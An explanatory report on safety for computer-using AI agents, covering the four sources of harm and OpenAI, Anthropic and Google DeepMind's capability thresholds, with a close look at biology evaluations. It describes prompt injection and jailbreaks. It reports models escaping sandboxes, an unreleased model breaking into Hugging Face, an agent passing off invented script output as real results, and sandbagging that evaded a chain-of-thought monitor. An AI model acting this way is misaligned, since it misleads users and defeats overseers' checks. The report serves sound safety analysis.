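# Safety classification and safeguards for general-purpose AI agents that use a computer

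## Agents that use a computer and the four ways they can cause harm

A computer-using agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. It reads a screen or web page, chooses a next step, carries it out with a mouse, keyboard, code or another tool, and checks the result, repeating this until it finishes the task or needs its user. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies, an agent can order groceries, move meetings and edit files, often inside the user's own accounts. OpenAI has sold such agents since January 2025, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have their own.

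Before releasing a model, the developer judges whether it could help someone cause severe harm, above all with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and assigns it a risk level under a safety framework. This framework is the company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tracks and what it must do when a model has them. The developer also adds safeguards. The risk level requires some of these, and software that can send email and spend money needs others at any level. At release, the company reports the risk level, safety tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. Most public knowledge about these agents comes from system cards, and so from the companies that sell the agents.

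### One task through the loop

A user might ask an agent to find a venue in London for 150 people, book it and email the guests. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the launch post for the model inside the company's first agent, Operator, divides each pass of the loop into perception, reasoning and action. Software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the text and images the model works from. The model then writes a chain of thought, written reasoning in which it compares the current screen with earlier ones and chooses the next step. Finally, it outputs a click, a scroll or some typing, which the software carries out on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A new screenshot shows the result. Because the model works from pixels, it can use websites built only for people, without a special programming interface.

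OpenAI tested the search half of this task. It asked Operator to find a concert hall on Tagvenue, a booking site, that would seat 150 people in London on a day in February 2025 for under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. Operator succeeded 3 times in 10. When the prompt also included a finishing time and a suggestion to look in the site's filters section, it succeeded 8 times in 10. Ten attempts per prompt is very few, but the gap suggests that wording a user would think trivial can greatly affect how often the agent succeeds.

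Agents have since become much better. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop computer, Operator's model scored 38.1% in January 2025, while people scored 72.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in September 2026, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The two models were tested on different versions of the benchmark, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much agents improved.

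Unlike a script, an agent can revise its plan when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent filing the receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive and, with the user's approval, revises its plan to take the policy into account. The booking task requires a similar change if the chosen hall is already taken. Someone then has to decide whether a more expensive hall is acceptable, and much of agent safety concerns whether the agent asks the user first.

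Current agents have more to work with than screenshots. For the booking, the parts might divide the work like this:

- A visual browser shows pages as a person sees them, which suits the venue's booking form.
- A text browser strips pages down to their words, so the agent can read forty venue descriptions quickly.
- A terminal, a command line where the agent runs code, compares the quotes.
- File handling lets the agent download the venue's contract and build a seating spreadsheet.
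- Connectors, links to outside services such as email, a calendar or cloud storage, supply a free date and the guests' addresses.
- Memory carries over facts from earlier sessions, for instance that two of the guests use wheelchairs.
- Subagents, further copies of a model that each take a piece of the job, check venues while the main agent drafts the invitation.

The harness is the software that ties these parts together. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails as parts of the harness. A rule that the agent must never pay a deposit without approval would also belong there.

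### From a moving cursor to an always-on agent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first widely available computer-using agent in October 2024. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* described a public beta in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could move a cursor, click and type if someone, in practice a developer, ran it in a suitable software setup.

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked on the live web through its own remote browser. At first, only US subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan could use it. Deep research, another OpenAI agent from early 2025, read many pages and wrote long reports. OpenAI later explained in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that Operator was poor at deep analysis, and that deep research could neither operate a website nor get past a login.

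ChatGPT agent combined the two on 17 July 2025 and added a terminal and connectors. All its tools shared one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file in the browser, change it with a command in the terminal and open the result in the browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists several restrictions at launch. OpenAI disabled memory because it feared an attacker might extract the contents. The terminal could fetch only images, certain datasets and associated information from the network. Connectors could read an inbox, but the user had to log in through the browser before the agent could act on a site.

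Anthropic began testing a Claude extension for Chrome in August 2025, which let the agent work in the browser where people are already logged in. Google offered developers a computer-use version of its Gemini model that October. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs on the desktop and works on a folder of the user's own files. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* that it could start a task on a schedule or in response to an event, using connected apps and the browser. ChatGPT agent could already repeat a finished task on a schedule, such as a weekly report, but ChatGPT Work could also update a presentation when feedback arrived by email.

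Agents released in autumn 2026 can keep working after a task ends. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes an agent with its own cloud computer that keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. Users choose whether it can only read their email or also send it. OpenAI launched its dots on 29 September. Each dot has a cloud computer and a browser, handles recurring work, follows up by text message, email and Slack, and often delegates to subagents, according to an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and, if the user allows it, to the user's own device, and they carry context from one channel to another, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI's Dots explained*. A dot with no assigned task does background research through the connected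 apps, with read-only access. On 2 December, OpenAI made dots available on the cheaper Plus plan and let them sign in to websites through password managers, Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*.

In under two years, the user's role changed as much as the tools did. Operator paused on email sites whenever its user went inactive or left the page, whereas a dot may encounter a new email while its user is asleep.

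### Four sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the dangers of the company's first agent by whether the user, the model or the website might be working against a good outcome. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* has nearly the same list: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Both lists put everything the model does wrong in one category. It is better to split that category in two, making four sources of harm, because a model that books the wrong date needs a different remedy from one that uses a colleague's password.

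A user may want to cause harm. OpenAI tested Operator with a request to order chemicals, including a regulated one, to a home address, and Operator refused. A user can try to get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The worst cases of misuse involve biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the safety frameworks exist mainly to address them.

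A third party may hijack the agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a venue's page might contain invisible instructions for any visiting agent to forward the guest list to a stranger. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In January 2025, OpenAI still classified prompt injections as a kind of model mistake. Six months later, the system card for ChatGPT agent listed them first in its table of product risks.

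An agent can cause harm by mistake, even when nobody intends any. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts that resembled expected everyday use, such as purchases and email management, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could undo eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. A sample of 100 prompts gives only a rough error rate, and later models are better, but an agent could easily make the same kinds of error with a booking and 150 invitations.

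The remaining source of harm is unauthorised action, a step the agent takes on its own that neither its user nor its developer permitted. For example, if the booking site rejects the user's account, the agent might find a colleague's saved login and book with that, even though nobody attacked it and it read the page correctly. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what software can reach, in order to finish a task. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish the job and to interpreting the user's permission too broadly. A more dramatic possibility is that a model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tests for this in every model it releases and says it does not currently see it in practice.

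The line between a mistake and an unauthorised action isn't sharp. Anthropic counts it as an honest mistake when an agent damages a shared resource that it believed was a test copy. Likewise, the booking agent makes a mistake if it cancels another event because it took the entry for a duplicate, but it takes an unauthorised action if it cancels the event to free the hall. The log of clicks may look identical in both cases. The distinction still matters because better models may not reduce both problems at once. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer errors but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

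Monitors and red teaming are used against all four sources of harm. A monitor is an automated system, separate from the agent's own training, that reads inputs, reasoning, actions or outputs and can block or flag them. Operator had one that watched the screen and paused the agent when something looked suspicious. In red teaming, people or models act as attackers to find weaknesses. For Operator, OpenAI recruited outside testers in twenty countries. Because the testers used a live internet connection, OpenAI advised them against tasks that could do real damage, and in some cases the testers built mock websites and mailboxes instead. OpenAI conceded that their findings might therefore miss the worst real-world cases.

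### All the tools in one session

The best-known account of why combining tools is dangerous is *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Willison names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

The booking task needs all three capabilities. The agent opens the user's contacts and calendar to learn who is coming and when, reads web pages written by strangers, any of which could contain an injection, and then sends email. Without the contacts, there would be no guest list to steal. Without strangers' pages, the attacker would have to find another way in, and without email or some other outward channel, the agent could not send the list out. But the agent cannot do the job without all three, so developers have to find ways to limit each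 capability while leaving it usable.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it expected prompt injections to do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had access to more tools at once. It told users that the overall risk was higher even with the new safeguards. Checking the tools doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic notes that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass a malware check and still load a document containing a prompt injection into the model's context.

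Willison's argument is about theft, but giving one agent several kinds of access also makes ordinary errors worse. If an agent that only searches for venues returns a wrong date, the user may notice. An agent that also has access to the calendar, payment details and mailbox can put the same wrong date into a contract and 150 invitations before anyone checks.

### The model and the product

Dots are a product that combines a model, GPT-6 Astra, with a harness, tools and a place to run. Risk levels apply mainly to models. When OpenAI launched dots, it kept Astra's levels of High for biology and Critical for cyber (the two thresholds in its framework, of which Critical is more severe) and referred readers to Astra's capability tests. For the product, it added rules on when a dot must stop and ask, new instructions for the separate model that reviews risky commands, and monitoring adapted to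 long-running work.

OpenAI rated Operator in a similar way. It built Operator's model on GPT-4o and reused GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity. It ran new tests only for risks that control of a mouse and keyboard could plausibly affect. One tested whether the agent could operate biological design tools and suppliers' websites, and the agent succeeded on 1% of those tasks. The other tested whether it could acquire money and computing power without help. OpenAI rated both risks Low.

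Assigning a level to the model rather than the product makes sense because one model may serve a dozen products, and its knowledge of biology is the same in each. But a harness can change what a model can do. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more elaborate one. The benchmark is unrelated to weapons, but the result shows why a level based on one harness could understate the danger with another. OpenAI warned in the ChatGPT agent card that its capability tests set only a lower bound, and that different scaffolding might reveal greater capabilities. With ChatGPT agent, the distinction between model and product was blurred from the start, because the name covered both a new model and its product, and OpenAI applied the High level to the "launch".

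A product can also be less safe than its model. Anthropic notes that a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undo good training. How much the product's setup matters depends on the source of harm. The frameworks mainly assess what a model could help a person do, so their levels apply most directly to users who intend harm. At the Critical cyber level they also cover the model's own conduct, and OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions from both misuse and misalignment. Hijacking and everyday mistakes depend far more on what the product connects to the model. For example, an agent without access to a mailbox can't forward the guest list from it, whatever its risk level.

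## Capability thresholds in the developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. The developer names an ability it would consider dangerous, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the developer must add safeguards before going further. Setting this threshold early means the company decides what counts as dangerous before it has a finished product to sell. How firmly the promise binds the developer depends on its wording and on who decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

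### Severe harm and the abilities OpenAI tracks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A drained bank account or a wrecked company database falls far below that threshold.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability, and there must be a plausible path from it to harm. That harm must be severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.

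OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds in three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI rated Operator for persuasion, but has since dropped that category and now handles persuasion through its usage policies. It also dropped the ratings "low" and "medium" because they had not affected its decisions in practice.

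OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study the risk without classified information. The list also includes long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). These abilities have no High or Critical threshold, but evidence of them can lead OpenAI to set stricter requirements for a model that has already reached High in a tracked category.

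### What High and Critical mean

A High capability significantly increases an existing danger. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Each tracked category has its own High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures the help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. If it instead compared each model with whatever was on the market, the threshold would rise as other companies' models improved.

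A model reaches the Critical threshold in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control treats as most dangerous. It also reaches the threshold if, when connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI mostly tests biology and uses the results for chemistry too, because biological weapons could do more damage.

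In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems with serious defences), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if, with tools, it can find and build zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The framework doesn't specify how many. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

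A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by several months in which jumps like the one from its o1 model to o3 repeatedly took a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI calls the faster progress a lagging indicator, and it could be confirmed only after the acceleration had lasted for months.

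### What each level requires

A model rated High in biology needs strong security controls, such as limits on who can access it, and safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it to outsiders. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before using it on a large scale inside the company. A model that can break out of a sandbox or bypass monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only the security controls.

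OpenAI's framework requires the company to argue that each known route to severe harm is blocked, but doesn't prescribe a fixed set of safeguards. To address misuse, OpenAI can argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For harm the model might cause on its own, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that oversight would stop a harmful action, or that the model's permissions are too narrow for it to do the damage.

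The duties at the Critical threshold begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. For all three categories, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The document doesn't contain that standard, and its appendix of example safeguards stops at High. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

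### From a test score to a launch decision

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, including important agents used only inside the company. It also applies to an existing model when a significant new feature makes its earlier assessment out of date.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts or a study in a real laboratory. It weighs all the evidence, including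 how good the tests were, and doesn't decide on test scores alone.

If the model has crossed a capability threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a summary of the Safeguards Report without the details that might help attackers.

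The Safety Advisory Group has little independent power. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and, under the framework, can make decisions without it. The group may ask outside experts for their opinions. The main checks are the board's oversight and a written record, and employees can request a summary of that record.

How OpenAI staffs this work is also unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. The framework gives its formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group and to leadership, so disbanding the team wouldn't change the written procedure, though it might affect the quality of the tests.

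One clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### The first Critical model and the unfinished rewrite

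The first real case for the halt rule came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training and evaluation.

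The halt was partial. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so partly because a different unreleased model had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI launched Astra two days later.

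The closest thing to a Critical standard in these announcements is a short passage in *Path to Astra*. It says safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, both during development and after release. If this passage counts as specifying a standard, OpenAI can say it complied with its own rule before launch. It's harder to say whether the work that continued in August was allowed, because the framework doesn't make clear whether the halt begins with a suspicion or only with a formal finding.

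OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before reaching this point, but it rated and released Astra under the version 2 definitions while a revision was under way. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the rewriting had begun, and OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach covering training as well as deployment.

Several related documents appeared in 2026:

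- In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers, including tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, but the company described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.
- In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still writing the rules.
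- In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

OpenAI still uses the High and Critical scale. On 5 November it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

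### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally used AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. Each level was a set of security and deployment safeguards, and a model moved up a level when it crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established this. Anthropic backed the levels with a promise to pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards that a model's abilities required.

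Version 3 (February 2026) removed that unilateral promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a safety roadmap with nonbinding public goals, and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and that no company can meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments.

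OpenAI's clause about competitors rests on similar reasoning but is narrower. It applies after a rival has released a dangerous system, and it still requires OpenAI to be more protective than that rival. Anthropic's condition depends on its position relative to other developers, which is harder for an outsider to check.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Its third version, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped. It also takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that tests give warning before a model reaches them. Once a model reaches a critical level,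 Google must review a safety case before releasing it. For the AI research levels, the review also applies to large-scale internal use.

| Framework and level | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (version 2, April 2025) | Meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting relevant flaws |
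| OpenAI, Critical (version 2, April 2025) | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle without people | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic (version 3, February 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons; a higher threshold covers novel weapons that could far exceed past catastrophes | No formal threshold |
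| Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The lower biological thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic describe nearly the same person, someone with some scientific training but no specialist skill. Google's threshold is based on expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to cause harm as well as on what the model can do for them. Two companies could therefore agree on every test result and still assign different levels. The frameworks differ more on cyber capabilities. The hacking ability that led OpenAI to classify Astra as Critical would have crossed no threshold in Anthropic's February policy, although Anthropic could still restrict such a model on other grounds.

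### The model alone or the model with its tools

A language model by itself only produces text. Whether it can break into a hardened server depends on whether it can run code, read the results and try again for hours, so a capability threshold has to specify, or at least assume, some set of tools.

OpenAI's framework calls for testing a model roughly as a capable attacker would use it, at the highest settings, with almost no refusals and with the best harness available. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the framework also calls for testers to try retraining it. The framework's definitions of Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity explicitly mention tools. When OpenAI's experts tested Astra on hardened software, they ran it in the standard harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, with web access and up to 64 subagents.

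There is a strong case for testing this way, because developers who buy access to a model can build their own harness. A rating based on the bare model, or on one cautious product, would miss what some customers will be able to do within weeks. But the rating then describes a model and harness together, and harnesses keep improving after the test. OpenAI acknowledges this and commits to reassessing when techniques improve. It doesn't say how large an improvement would require a new rating, though the gap between Astra's benchmark scores with two different harnesses suggests that the jumps can be big.

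For biology, the High threshold concerns novices, who may not be able to assemble an elaborate harness. A test with expert-built tools could therefore overstate the help a novice would get, at least until somebody packages those tools into a product. An always-on agent with a browser, a terminal and subagents is such a product, so this objection to the test is weaker than it was in 2024.

The framework's Capabilities Report covers what the model can do in the strongest realistic setup, while its Safeguards Report covers one particular deployment. This division suggests that OpenAI can count a product's narrow permissions as a safeguard but shouldn't use them to justify giving the model a lower capability level.

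### How much "cannot rule out" proves

On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, and by 1 September it believed that Astra did. The first finding was enough for OpenAI to pause work and tighten security. Acting on this lower standard of proof seems right, because a false alarm delays work by some weeks, whereas a missed threshold could leave a very capable hacking model training in an environment it can escape.

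The phrase isn't part of the framework's formal test. Under version 2, OpenAI is to judge from all the evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, and to start preparing safeguards when a model appears likely to cross one. The framework doesn't set a probability above which OpenAI must treat a threshold as crossed.

A standard this easy to meet also becomes less informative as models improve, because "cannot rule out" may end up applying to every new model. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it said that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Better evidence, such as a trial in a real laboratory, takes so long to gather that a stronger model may be released before the trial ends.

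OpenAI's biology ratings for Astra depend heavily on where it put the burden of proof. As a precaution, it treated the model as High, while noting that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It reasoned the other way for Critical, concluding that it need not treat Astra as Critical because the model scored below the indicative threshold on four proxy tests. Yet OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary, described three of them as difficult to set, and based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Low scores on such tests are some evidence of safety, but they don't rule out the capability in the sense OpenAI required for cyber in August.

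Ruling out an ability also requires confidence that the model tried. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading only its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it hid anything in its real capability tests, but it weakens any future argument that a model lacks an ability based on a low score alone. Under the framework, the options are to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

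OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also vague about safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document isn't much of a commitment. The objection is fair, because a company that is 90% sure its safeguards will hold and one that is 99.9% sure could both claim to comply, and that difference matters a great deal when thousands of lives are at stake.

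### Harms that trigger no threshold

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for prompt injection or ordinary mistakes. The reason can be seen in OpenAI's criteria, which require severe harm. An agent that sends a guest list to a stranger or books the wrong date does far less harm than that. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports prompt-injection tests under robustness and tests for unintended purchases or data leaks under alignment, both outside the section on the Preparedness Framework.

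The boundary has one exception. OpenAI also intends its safeguards against a misaligned model for one that an adversary has subverted. A prompt injection that turned an agent with Astra's abilities against a power grid would therefore fall within the framework, because of the scale of the harm.

Below that scale, the framework does not require OpenAI to delay a launch, whatever the model scores on a prompt-injection test. Protection comes from training and from product rules, such as limits on which accounts the agent can reach and a confirmation policy for when it must stop and ask the user. Whether a dot booking a venue may pay the deposit therefore depends on the product's rules, since the Critical rating covers only how OpenAI guards the model's hacking ability.

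## Deciding the level of biological risk

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the High safeguards for biology and chemistry, which it described as a precaution. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold of being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI argued that small gains had added up. Its previous models were already close to the High threshold, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but together they could take a model over the threshold without a clear jump in any single release.

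The same argument applies to every later model that improves slightly on the one before it. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family as High, including Luna, the cheapest.

Anthropic had tightened Claude Opus 4's safeguards on similar grounds two months before ChatGPT agent was released. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI reasonably asked whether the tests support such decisions. ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed.

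### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI ran key biology tests on a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Most of the questions were about troubleshooting failed experiments. OpenAI hypothesizes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack.

The first troubleshooting test used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.

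For the second test, ProtocolQA, testers inserted a serious error into a published laboratory procedure, described the bad result and asked how to fix it. The model had to write short answers to 108 such questions. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison, but lower than 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience.

The third test was a multiple-choice set that OpenAI built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. It covered tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench or from colleagues and rarely write down. Every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below 80%, the score for the experts' most common answer to each question.

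The models beat most experts on multiple-choice questions but did worse than the typical expert when they had to write an answer. The tests also covered different subjects, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But ProtocolQA, which required written answers, seems closer to real use, since someone with a failed experiment isn't given four possible explanations to choose from.

SecureBio also compared the agent with o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Its staff picked hard questions that o3 answered correctly in at most 3 of 10 runs, and control questions that o3 always got right. On 25 virology questions, the agent performed like o3, answering the 10 controls correctly and failing the 15 hard ones. It did worse than o3 on small sets of questions about human pathogens and molecular biology. However, the product seemed to change during those tests. The agent stopped running long chains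 of searches and answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning, so those scores are weak evidence of what it can do at full strength.

The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a test of expertise that few scientists have. SecureBio chose ten questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search, such as finding a fact that appears in only one publication. The agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample was tiny, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a model that was no better overall but got different questions wrong would have looked like an improvement.

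I still give the result some weight because other testers noticed the same strength. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and found that it cited obscure papers more accurately than earlier models. It could also handle a request with several parts, from background reading to experimental design, in one session.

Its work with tools was less reliable. When it couldn't install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. o3 had done the same after similar failures. An expert might catch this, but a novice could spend weeks on the invented results.

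The most direct evidence about users came from seven biosafety and biosecurity experts, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 on a 1-to-10 scale. It performed like a subject expert on knowledge questions but did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical glitches.

The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, meaning help that lets a person do more than other resources already allow. They expected the greatest uplift for graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and even a semi-experienced one could lose months of work and thousands of dollars because of the model's mistakes.

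That finding is hard to apply to a threshold about novices. The experts worried about a resourceful, persistent novice, but their evidence was strongest for people who already had laboratory experience. The tests made a High rating defensible as a precaution, but they fell far short of showing that it was correct.

### What browsing adds and how it contaminates tests

Browsing lets an agent find answers that the underlying model doesn't know. This is useful to customers, but during a test the agent may find the test's own answers online, which testers call contamination. The score then rises even though the model hasn't shown the ability the testers wanted to measure.

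Contamination can change whether a model appears to outperform human experts. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for a helpful-only o3 with browsing, just above the median scientist's 42%. After further work to remove contamination, o3 scored below the median scientist, though the drop may have been small.

Some of what an agent looks up is real assistance, though, and shouldn't be dismissed as contamination. An answer key on the web won't help someone whose own experiment has failed in a new way, but a paper containing the one detail they need might help a great deal, whether or not the model did any reasoning to find it. SecureBio's ten literature questions tested the search for such details.

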